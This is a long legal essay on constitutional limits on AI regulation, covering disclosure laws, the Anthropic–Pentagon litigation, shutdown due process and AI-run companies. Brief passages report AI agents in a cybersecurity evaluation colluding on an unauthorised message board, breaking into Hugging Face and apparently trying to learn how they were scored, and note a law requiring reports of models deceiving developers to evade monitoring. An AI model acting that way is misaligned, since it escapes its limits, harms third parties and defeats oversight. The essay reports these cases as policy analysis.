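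The vagueness claim rests on due process, which requires a law to give fair notice of what it demands. xAI objected that AB 2013 did not define "dataset" and that its list of topics was not exhaustive. Bernal noted that xAI used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty, and he reasoned that twelve listed topics gave more guidance than many valid laws do. He left some questions for later, including whether the law distinguishes data used for "training" from data used for "development".

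### Trade secrets as property

The leading case on trade-secret claims is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Companies that wanted to sell pesticides had to give the federal government health and safety data. Monsanto challenged a 1978 law that let officials publish much of this data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Takings Clause, and that its value lies in the power to keep others from having it.

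Whether the government had taken that property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data:

- **Before October 1972**, no law promised secrecy, and pesticide makers knew that theirs was a regulated industry. Disclosure was not a taking.
- **From then until the 1978 law**, a statute expressly promised to protect data that a company had marked as a trade secret. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
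- **After the 1978 law**, Monsanto knew the terms and submitted data anyway in order to sell its products. Disclosure was not a taking.

Even for the middle period, the Court refused to block disclosure, because Monsanto could sue for compensation.

AB 2013 became law in September 2024 but covers models released from 2022, so xAI's best claim concerns data it gathered before it could have known about the disclosure requirement. Its claim is weaker for later models. Even the earlier data is not clearly comparable to Monsanto's from the 1970s, since California's trade-secret law protected developers against theft but did not expressly promise that the state would never require disclosure. xAI also argues that forced publication is itself a taking, whatever the company expected. If a court accepts that argument, the timing will matter much less.

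Bernal did not have to decide this, because xAI had not shown that it had a trade secret. xAI admitted in its complaint that many developers use overlapping datasets, and did not allege that its own were unusual in content or size. Bernal criticized its "generalized, abstract" pleading (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). He accepted that details about datasets could, hypothetically, be trade secrets. xAI can try again with specifics, which it could ask to file under seal.

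Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, calls AB 2013 "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". That comparison helps California more against the speech claim than against the property claim. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), another federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette companies' ingredient lists public, because it would have taken their trade secrets. But that law required companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, which is much closer to a recipe than the general summary AB 2013 requires.

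### The appeal

xAI appealed, and Bernal paused the case in his own court. On November 18, 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel heard argument. xAI wants strict scrutiny. California, which had argued for intermediate scrutiny before Bernal, now asks for a less demanding test and treats the summaries as facts about a product. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had not ruled by November 28 and that the duty to publish remained in force.

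Forrest's question is hard for the state to answer. If consumers' interest in a product is enough to justify a disclosure law, a legislature can ask for almost anything, because some consumer will be interested. The state's best answer is probably that the other parts of the test limit what it can demand. A demand for every document in a dataset would be unduly burdensome, and a demand for an essay on whether the data is racist would not be purely factual.

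The judges could avoid most of this by agreeing with Bernal that the record is too thin. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI on speech grounds could endanger safety disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that a ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten them less.

The Supreme Court may reach the issue through the Oregon drug case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) lists two questions from the drug companies' petition: whether a duty to report product information is subject only to intermediate scrutiny, and whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect to keep trade secrets from disclosure. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its views. Morgan, who opposes the Oregon law, cites an estimate in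 *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech Law* (2026) that the Court goes on to hear 70% to 75% of such cases. xAI filed a brief supporting the drug companies.

### Inspections and the right to object first

A regulator may want to examine a model itself rather than rely on the developer's description. The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches then apply, and the Supreme Court applied them to routine inspections in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months.

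The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule, five votes to four. It held that the owner must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing a penalty for refusing. This protection is modest because the police can start with an administrative subpoena, a simple form that needs no evidence of wrongdoing, and most owners would presumably comply. Officers who suspect that someone will alter the records can guard them until the hearing.

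"Closely regulated" industries get less protection from inspections, but the Court said it had recognised only four: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining, and running car junkyards. Inspectors in these industries may need neither a warrant nor a prior hearing if surprise inspections are necessary and the statute limits when and how they happen. The majority kept hotels off the list partly because nothing inherent in running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". A state could argue that training the most powerful AI models does pose such a risk, but the industry is young and lacks the history of regulation that liquor and firearms have.

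That history could matter for trade secrets too, since Monsanto's expectations depended partly on how heavily the government already regulated pesticides. Each safety law that survives makes it a little harder for developers to claim that they didn't expect regulation. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers, limits this effect. The Court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a favour for which the government may demand property, and it distinguished *Monsanto* because "raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". Developers and regulators would disagree about whether an AI model is more like an ordinary product or a dangerous one.

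### Four duties compared

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. Both require safety frameworks and incident reports, but neither gives officials a general power to inspect model weights.

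| Duty | Compelled speech | Trade secrets | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training data (AB 2013) | Probably valid as commercial speech | Depends on how much detail the state demands | No serious issue |
| Published safety framework (SB 53, RAISE) | The most uncertain of the four | Low risk where the law allows redactions | No serious issue |
| Report of a dangerous incident (SB 53, RAISE) | Probably valid, especially if it goes only to officials | Low risk if officials keep it confidential | Little issue |
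| Inspection of weights by a government evaluator (neither law) | Little issue | Severe loss if the weights leak | Developer needs a chance to object first |

Safety frameworks are harder to defend than data summaries because they contain judgments. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it decides that a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as one that kills more than 50 people, and how it will respond. The closest unfavourable precedent is a Ninth Circuit decision that blocked a California law on children's online safety. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the court objected to making businesses "opine on and mitigate" the risk that children would see harmful content. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise makes it give opinions about danger, and that a framework for stopping a model from explaining how to build weapons is partly about the content of speech.

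California could answer that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and requires it only to publish and follow them. This resembles disclosing existing policies, which *X Corp.* seemed to allow. The state's claim that a framework is commercial speech is weaker. Buyers may care about catastrophic risk, but most of the people it threatens are not customers. A court that read the commercial-speech category literally could therefore apply strict scrutiny to the law because its disclosures serve the wider public and not only buyers.

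Incident reports are less exposed to these claims because they go to the government. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. RAISE generally allows 72 hours. SB 53 also exempts the reports from the state's public records law. PhRMA (2026) complains that *Stolfi* applies only intermediate scrutiny to all reports to government that contain product-specific information, a standard that would help a state defend SB 53. A corporate developer also cannot refuse to file a report because it would be incriminating, since *Hale v. Henkel* denied corporations the privilege against self-incrimination.

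Some reports do require judgment. SB 53 requires a developer to report when a model deceives it to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Engineers could honestly disagree about whether that has happened. This uncertainty helps a developer more in contesting a fine for a missed report than in challenging the entire reporting requirement.

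**Inspecting a model's weights** may expose a trade secret, depending on who gets access to them. The weights stay secret if an evaluator only runs tests on the developer's own computers. If an agency copies them, they could be stolen, and a thief could destroy most of their commercial value and run the model without safeguards. A careful statute would therefore keep the weights on the developer's premises, bind the evaluator to confidentiality, and let the developer challenge the order before a judge. Such a statute would probably satisfy *Patel*. The judge's review would cause delay, which may be tolerable for an annual audit but not when officials think a model is already causing harm. In a true emergency, the Fourth Amendment allows a search without prior review, though officials would have to justify it afterwards.

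### Access by agreement

Some developers have agreed to give outside evaluators more access to their models than any state law requires. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

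The limits in *NIFLA*, *Monsanto* and *Patel* do not apply to these arrangements, because the evaluators are private organisations and the developers have consented. Consent would also remove most of the difficulty if the evaluator were a government agency. The evaluator can therefore read internal documents and question staff without a dispute over levels of scrutiny. But its access depends on the contract. A developer can narrow the scope at renewal or decline to sign at all, and the developers that most need an audit may be the least willing to agree to it.

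If a legislature made this kind of access a legal duty, developers could raise the constitutional objections again. A developer that had already given outsiders access would find it harder to argue that an audit was unduly burdensome. It could still argue that its secrets were property, because sharing a secret under a confidentiality agreement does not normally end its legal protection.

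## Due process and compensation when government orders a model shut down

If an official orders a model shut down after an alarming audit, the developer can claim procedural due process, meaning notice and a chance to respond. It may also claim that the government has taken its property and must pay for it. The closest American rulings come from a 2026 dispute between Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The government ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude and told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, but it did not order Anthropic to shut Claude down.

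### Two limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical way to enforce them. The Department did not seem worried by them. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

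That autumn the Department asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the military. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

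Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using its technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the same day that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3, Hegseth signed a formal designation under a procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Lawfare calls the designation unprecedented.

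Anthropic sued, and on August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for it on nearly every claim (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She held that § 3252 covers adversaries who might secretly sabotage a military system, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. Lin also found two constitutional violations. These findings matter more for other developers because the Constitution limits officials whichever statute they use.

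### Punishment for speech

Lin's first constitutional finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

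Lin found that the evidence contradicted the government's argument that it objected to a contract term and would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had kept quiet. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which he is unlikely to have written if he expected the company to sabotage military software.

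Few officials reveal their motives so openly. A developer that suspected retaliation behind a carefully worded safety order would have much more trouble proving it.

### The right to answer first

Lin also found that the government should have heard from Anthropic before acting. Due process applies only when the government takes away life, liberty or property, and damage to a reputation is not enough by itself. Under the "stigma-plus" test, a plaintiff has lost a form of liberty if officials damage its reputation and also remove a legal right or status. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), for example, officials posted notices that named people as excessive drinkers and made it illegal to sell them alcohol. For Anthropic, the stigma was being officially labelled an adversary of the United States, and the "plus" was losing the right to be considered for federal work and to deal with defence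 contractors.

Lin relied heavily on *Hesai v. Department of Defense*, which the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for certain contracts. The appeals court held that officials should have warned the company, shown it their unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing.

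Both rulings recognise a company's liberty, although the Supreme Court said in *Riggs* (1906) that the liberty protected by the Fourteenth Amendment belongs only to natural persons. The Fifth Amendment, which applies to the federal government, also uses the word "liberty". Lin's discussion of due process does not mention *Riggs*, and nothing in it suggests that the government raised the point. Corporate rights grew in a similar way after *Santa Clara*, with such objections left undiscussed.

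Once a court finds a protected interest, it has to decide how much of a hearing the government must give, and when. The test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments without first holding a full hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how much extra procedure would reduce that risk;
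3. the government's interest, including the cost and delay of extra procedure.

Eldridge lost because disability decisions depend largely on medical records, which he could dispute in writing before the payments stopped, and because he could recover any money he should have received through a full hearing afterwards.

The second factor weighed most in Anthropic's favour. Michael warned in his memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic could easily have corrected this, because a deployed Claude model does not change by itself, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down inside the Department's systems, and the Department tests each new model before using it. The government eventually stopped defending the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. But the Department decides when to install a new version,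 so Lin saw no reason why the Department could not have heard from Anthropic first.

*Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014) applies similar reasoning to property. President Obama had ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell four wind-farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that even in a national security case, Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond before losing its property. A developer fighting a shutdown could probably rely on *Ralls* without having to prove stigma, because the order would stop it from using something it owns.

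In a real emergency, officials can act first and hold the hearing later. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago inspectors seize and destroy poultry they considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards if they were wrong. Lin gave the example of freezing a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. She held that the government needs a specific reason for haste and that a general appeal to national security is not enough.

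She did not decide whether Anthropic had a property interest in its existing contracts or in anything else, or whether the government had discriminated against the content or viewpoint of Anthropic's speech. She also did not recognise any right to a government contract. The Department can still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from someone else.

### The designation that survived

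Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Challenges to such exclusions go straight to the D.C. Circuit, which in April refused to suspend this one while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court supervision of how the military obtains AI during a war (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

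On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but reasoned that this statute covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had said it has no remote kill switch. Katsas answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department cannot keep using old versions forever.

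The court also rejected both constitutional claims. It held that the need to move quickly allowed the Department to wait until after the exclusion to hear from Anthropic. It considered any breach of the statute's notice rule harmless, because the Department later sent its evidence, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused to change his mind. It rejected the speech claim because it found that the Department had acted in response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy.

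The two statutes define supply chain risk differently, so the courts could disagree about whether Anthropic was one. The constitutional disagreement is harder to explain. Lin was also reviewing the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, and it was difficult to see how either protected military software. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion. But the courts drew opposite conclusions about notice from much the same events, and Lin's view is more convincing. Hegseth had announced in February that "This decision is final," so his refusal to reconsider in June is weak evidence of what he would have done if he had heard from Anthropic before committing himself in public.

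Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as requiring deliberate deception because it appears in the statute alongside words like "sabotage". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* sides with the government, arguing that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. That risk is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to treat an open contract term as a security threat.

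Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The second exclusion remains in force for now. The government appealed Lin's earlier preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

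A developer that proves only that an agency denied it notice or a hearing might get the proper procedure while its model stays off. In *Hesai*, the court sent the case back for a proper procedure but left the company on the list in the meantime. Lin cancelled the § 3252 designation because she had also found that the statute did not allow it.

### Laws that apply to every developer

A legislature can avoid individual hearings by passing a general law. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Company v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40%, and an owner complained that it had received no hearing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered that when a rule affects a large number of people, it is impractical to hear each of them, and that they protect themselves through their power over the lawmakers. He distinguished an earlier Denver case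 in which particular owners did have a right to a hearing when officials charged them for paving a street according to how much each one benefited.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (*Reason*, 2026). If Congress passed it, no developer could object that it had not had a hearing before this general pause began. But if the government claimed that a particular company's model had a precursor trait, the company would normally have a right to challenge the evidence.

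Congress could also name a single model or company in a statute. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial, but a law can name someone without punishing them. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit rejected a bill of attainder challenge to a law that named TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, because it saw the law as a security measure.

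### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The railroads in *Smyth v. Ames* used due process to protect the return on their property, but an owner today would usually bring a takings claim. Such a claim is difficult for a developer because the government can often destroy the value of a business without taking anything in the legal sense.

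In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), Justice John Marshall Harlan held that Kansas owed nothing to Peter Mugler, who had built a brewery before the state banned making beer. The ban reduced the property's value from about $10,000 to no more than $2,500, but Harlan reasoned that a ban on a use that lawmakers consider harmful to the public does not take the property. This reasoning fits an order to stop offering a dangerous model fairly well, because the developer still owns the weights and the computers but may not use them to offer the model.

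The Supreme Court went further in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), upholding a Virginia order that owners cut down red cedars near apple orchards because the cedars carried a fungus that damaged apple trees. The state did not pay for the cedars, although the owners could keep the wood. The Court reasoned that the state had to choose which kind of property to save, and apples were much more important to its economy. This is the government's best precedent for ordering a developer to delete a model without compensation. But the cedars threatened other people's property where they stood, and the government would have to show that stored weights pose a similar threat.

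Courts apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) to most modern claims that a regulation has taken property. The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The Supreme Court ruled for the city after considering the economic effect on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. It looked at the terminal property as a whole, not only at the airspace above it.

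A court applying these factors to a model would first have to decide what counts as the whole property. The loss looks total if the court considers only the banned model, but much smaller if it considers all the developer's models and computers. A developer that trained its model after Congress had authorised emergency shutdowns would have less reason to expect compensation, much as Monsanto did in *Ruckelshaus* once it had notice that the law allowed disclosure.

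David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and two years later South Carolina banned building on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a regulation that removes all economic value from land requires compensation, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. But Justice Antonin Scalia added that an owner of personal property, meaning property other than land, should know that new regulation of business "might even render his property economically worthless". This remark favours the government because model weights are not land.

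*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limits the effect of Scalia's remark. The government had required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for it, 47% in one year, to support prices. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking even though raisins are personal property. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that people may expect the government to regulate their goods but not to take them away. An agency that ordered a developer to hand over its weights for government use would almost certainly have to pay.

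An order to delete the weights falls between *Miller* and *Horne*. The developer loses the weights, as it would if the agency took them, but the government gets nothing it can use. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), owners of devices that make guns fire faster challenged Maryland's ban on possessing them. A federal appeals court ruled against the owners, partly because the law did not make them give the devices to the state or anyone else. That suggests a deletion order may not require compensation, but one judge dissented, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

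A takings claim is also a poor way to keep a model running, because courts will normally let the government go ahead if the owner can sue for compensation later. The main effect would be to make the agency more cautious, since an official who may cost the Treasury billions of dollars will probably want strong evidence first.

### Suspension, modification and deletion

Officials may call all of these orders a "shutdown", but they have different legal consequences.

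| Order | When the developer should get a hearing | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension, with the weights preserved | Soon afterwards, if the danger is urgent; otherwise before | Unlikely for a short suspension |
| Forced modification, such as retraining | Usually before, unless the model must keep running and is dangerous without the change | Unlikely, unless the change destroys most of the model's value |
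| Deletion of every copy of the weights | Before, in almost every case | Unsettled |

Officials rarely need to delete a model urgently, because they can suspend it instead. Suspension gives them time to hear the developer, and under *Mathews* the risk of an irreversible mistake weighs heavily in favour of waiting. The weights may also be evidence of what went wrong. Deletion would be urgent only if storing the weights were itself dangerous, for example if thieves were about to copy them and nobody could disconnect the storage in time.

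The leading case on temporary bans, *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), favours the government. The Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. But land there will probably still be valuable after 32 months, while competitors may overtake an AI model within a few months. A long suspension could therefore cost a developer nearly as much as deletion, and judges should consider that loss when deciding how soon the developer gets a hearing.

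An order to modify a model costs the developer least if the developer can keep a copy of the old weights. But such an order raises the most serious free-speech objection when the agency wants to change what the model will say.

### Closing a service that carries speech

An order to shut down a model can also raise a speech objection. *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the best guide. Congress had barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok and some of its users argued that closing the service would silence them.

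The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny because the government's reason for the law, preventing China from collecting data about Americans, was unrelated to what people said on the app. The justices also noted that the law let TikTok stay open if it changed owners. They stressed that the ruling was narrow, so it does not give Congress a general power to close services it considers dangerous.

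An order to stop a model because it breaks into computers would resemble the TikTok law, especially if the developer could restart the service by fixing the fault, but an order based on what the model tells users about an election would not.

The government may argue that the First Amendment doesn't apply. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York closed an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, and the Supreme Court saw no free-speech issue, even though the shop could no longer sell books. A break-in by AI agents is at least as far from speech as prostitution. But a chatbot with millions of users is a much larger source of information than one bookshop. A judge might follow the TikTok case, assume that the First Amendment applies, and uphold the order anyway, and the next developer could then cite that assumption.

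### An order with a 24-hour deadline

The hardest case for due process would be an AI system that had already escaped from a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

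Suppose something similar happens after Congress has authorized an agency to suspend any model that poses an immediate danger to the public. The developer reports the break-in on Monday. Customers are using the same model, so on Tuesday the agency orders the developer to suspend it within 24 hours and preserve the weights. The agency sends a summary of its evidence, invites a written reply, and promises a hearing within ten days.

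The developer would probably ask a judge to block the order before the deadline. Its best argument would be that the agency wrongly treated the test as evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. The agents in the test were told to attack computers and perhaps had fewer safeguards, while most customers use the model to write code or answer questions. This creates a serious risk of error under *Mathews*. A short conversation could reduce that risk, so the agency should at least talk to the developer's engineers during the 24 hours.

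I would still expect the order to take effect.

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately halt a mine that endangered the public, because the operator could get a quick review afterwards. An AI model that customers could use to attack other people's computers presents a similar danger, and a ten-day suspension does limited harm if the agency is wrong. The D.C. Circuit's refusal to pause Anthropic's exclusion also suggests that judges will give little weight to one company's lost revenue when officials cite a security threat.

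Some changes to the facts would help the developer. If the agency waited two months after the break-in and then demanded action in 24 hours, a judge would want to know why the matter had suddenly become urgent. It would look just as odd if the agency's own staff kept using the model. If the agency could have cut off only the model's ability to run programs and reach the internet, it would also have to explain why it needed to suspend the whole service.

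An official's angry remarks about the developer might not be enough to defeat the order. Lin ruled for Anthropic partly because the government could not prove that it would have acted without the company's public criticism. After a break-in involving hundreds of agents, the agency would have an obvious reason to act whether or not the developer had criticised it.

The order might also fail to stop every copy of the model. Anthropic could not shut down the Claude models running on the Department of War's systems, and other developers may have no control over copies that operators run on their own computers. The agency would have to order those operators to stop too, and each could claim its own right to a hearing. If the developer had published the weights, an order to the developer would do little about copies people had already downloaded.

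By the end of the ten days, the agency should be able to say what the developer must fix before restarting the model. If the agency wanted the weights deleted instead, it would need new evidence that suspension was not enough, and the developer should be able to challenge that evidence before any deletion.

### Safety limits and the developer's own decisions

The rights that help a developer resist a shutdown can also help it resist pressure to make a model less safe. Anthropic went to court after refusing to remove limits it considered necessary, and Lin's ruling protected it from punishment for defending those limits in public. If courts weakened these rights so that shutdown orders were easier to enforce, officials could also more easily punish a company for keeping its safeguards.

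This protection has a large gap because the government can buy from a company with fewer limits. The D.C. Circuit's ruling widens the gap by allowing the Department to treat a refusal of its terms as a security risk. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so Lin did not have to decide whether the government could force a developer to supply a model without its usual limits.

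These rights restrain only the government, so none of them prevents a developer from suspending, retraining or deleting its own model. Customers might sue if the developer had promised to keep the service running, but that would be an ordinary contract dispute.

The government may sometimes want a model to keep running when its developer does not. In his announcement, Hegseth told Anthropic to continue serving the Department for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Anthropic had offered to help with the transition, so the threat was never tested. But a developer that wanted to switch off its model after discovering a dangerous fault could invoke its own constitutional rights to challenge an order to keep it on.

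## Companies run by AI agents

Anthropic and xAI went to court because their human managers decided to. If an AI agent managed a company, the agent might decide to sue, and the company would be the plaintiff. The judge would not have to decide whether the agent is a person, because the law already treats the company as one.

AI agents have begun to do a manager's work. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, an experimental San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. Company law may even allow an agent to run a business that no human owns.

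### Bayern's company without members

A limited liability company (LLC) is a form of business whose owners, called members, are not personally responsible for its debts. The members set its rules in an operating agreement, and state law lets them choose almost any rules they like. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued since 2014 that this freedom already allows software to control a company. His method has three steps:

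1. A human being files the usual papers to form an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The member adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The member withdraws. The company continues without any members, and the agreement still ties it to the software.

The company can own property, make contracts and sue, and it has to act on the software's output, although the software itself never becomes a legal person. A program that rented out computing power could collect the rent in the company's name and spend it on its own running costs, and no human would be entitled to the profit.

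The argument relies on the fact that the requirements for forming an LLC do not explicitly demand human agency, as *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) summarises it. The third step is the weak point, because the uniform LLC act, a model law that many states have adopted, dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern answers that an operating agreement can override this rule, because it is not on the act's list of rules that an agreement may not change.

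Two objections make that answer doubtful. The act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is unclear what force one has when no members are left. Legislators also probably included the 90 days to give a company time to find a new owner after a death or bankruptcy, which gives little support for letting it operate without an owner forever. A lawyer could try to avoid both objections by forming two LLCs and making each the only member of the other.

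A judge would probably dissolve a memberless company if a creditor or the state's attorney general asked. Until then, the company could keep trading, because the officials who register companies do not normally check whether a company still has members.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, largely accepted Bayern's reading of the law and thought it described a danger. He warned that such companies would do best in crime, because they would have no human controller to jail. They could also move quickly to another state or country if one government tried to control them. He doubted that governments would stop this, since they often do not know who controls the companies they register and they compete for registration fees.

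Brensing thinks that laws requiring companies to report their real owners, such as the federal Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, have partly met these concerns. But *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that the federal rules now exempt companies created in the United States. LoPucki's point about fees also still holds, since Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year from the companies registered there, about a third of the state's revenue.

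### Delaware's draft bill

In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!", according to Spotlight Delaware. A state committee had already spent months studying the idea, and in June it proposed a bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). The bill would create a new legal entity, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), and a supervised trial to test it.

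An AI agent must manage the AIC. The draft defines an agent as software that makes autonomous decisions to achieve set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The agent conducts the company's business and must record every action it takes. If the company loses its agent, the owner has 30 days to appoint another and must run the business in the meantime. By contrast, the directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must be human beings.

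The draft does not make AI agents legal persons in general, but its definition of "person" includes an AI agent when the word refers to the manager. This looks like a drafting convenience, but so was the federal definition of "person" that helped Hobby Lobby win religious rights. Legislators who want to avoid a similar surprise should add that the draft's definition gives the agent no rights.

Each AIC has one member. The draft would allow a human to be the member, but during the trial only a Delaware business entity may take part. The member must put in enough cash to make the AIC "adequately capitalized" and must add more if the AIC falls short. The AIC needs sufficient capital for its type of business and must hold a minimum amount of cash, which the draft leaves to the Secretary of State to set. If the member fails to pay in what it owes, the AIC's creditors can enforce the obligation.

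In return, the member is generally not liable for what the AIC does. The member loses this protection if it uses the company for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it lets the company do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

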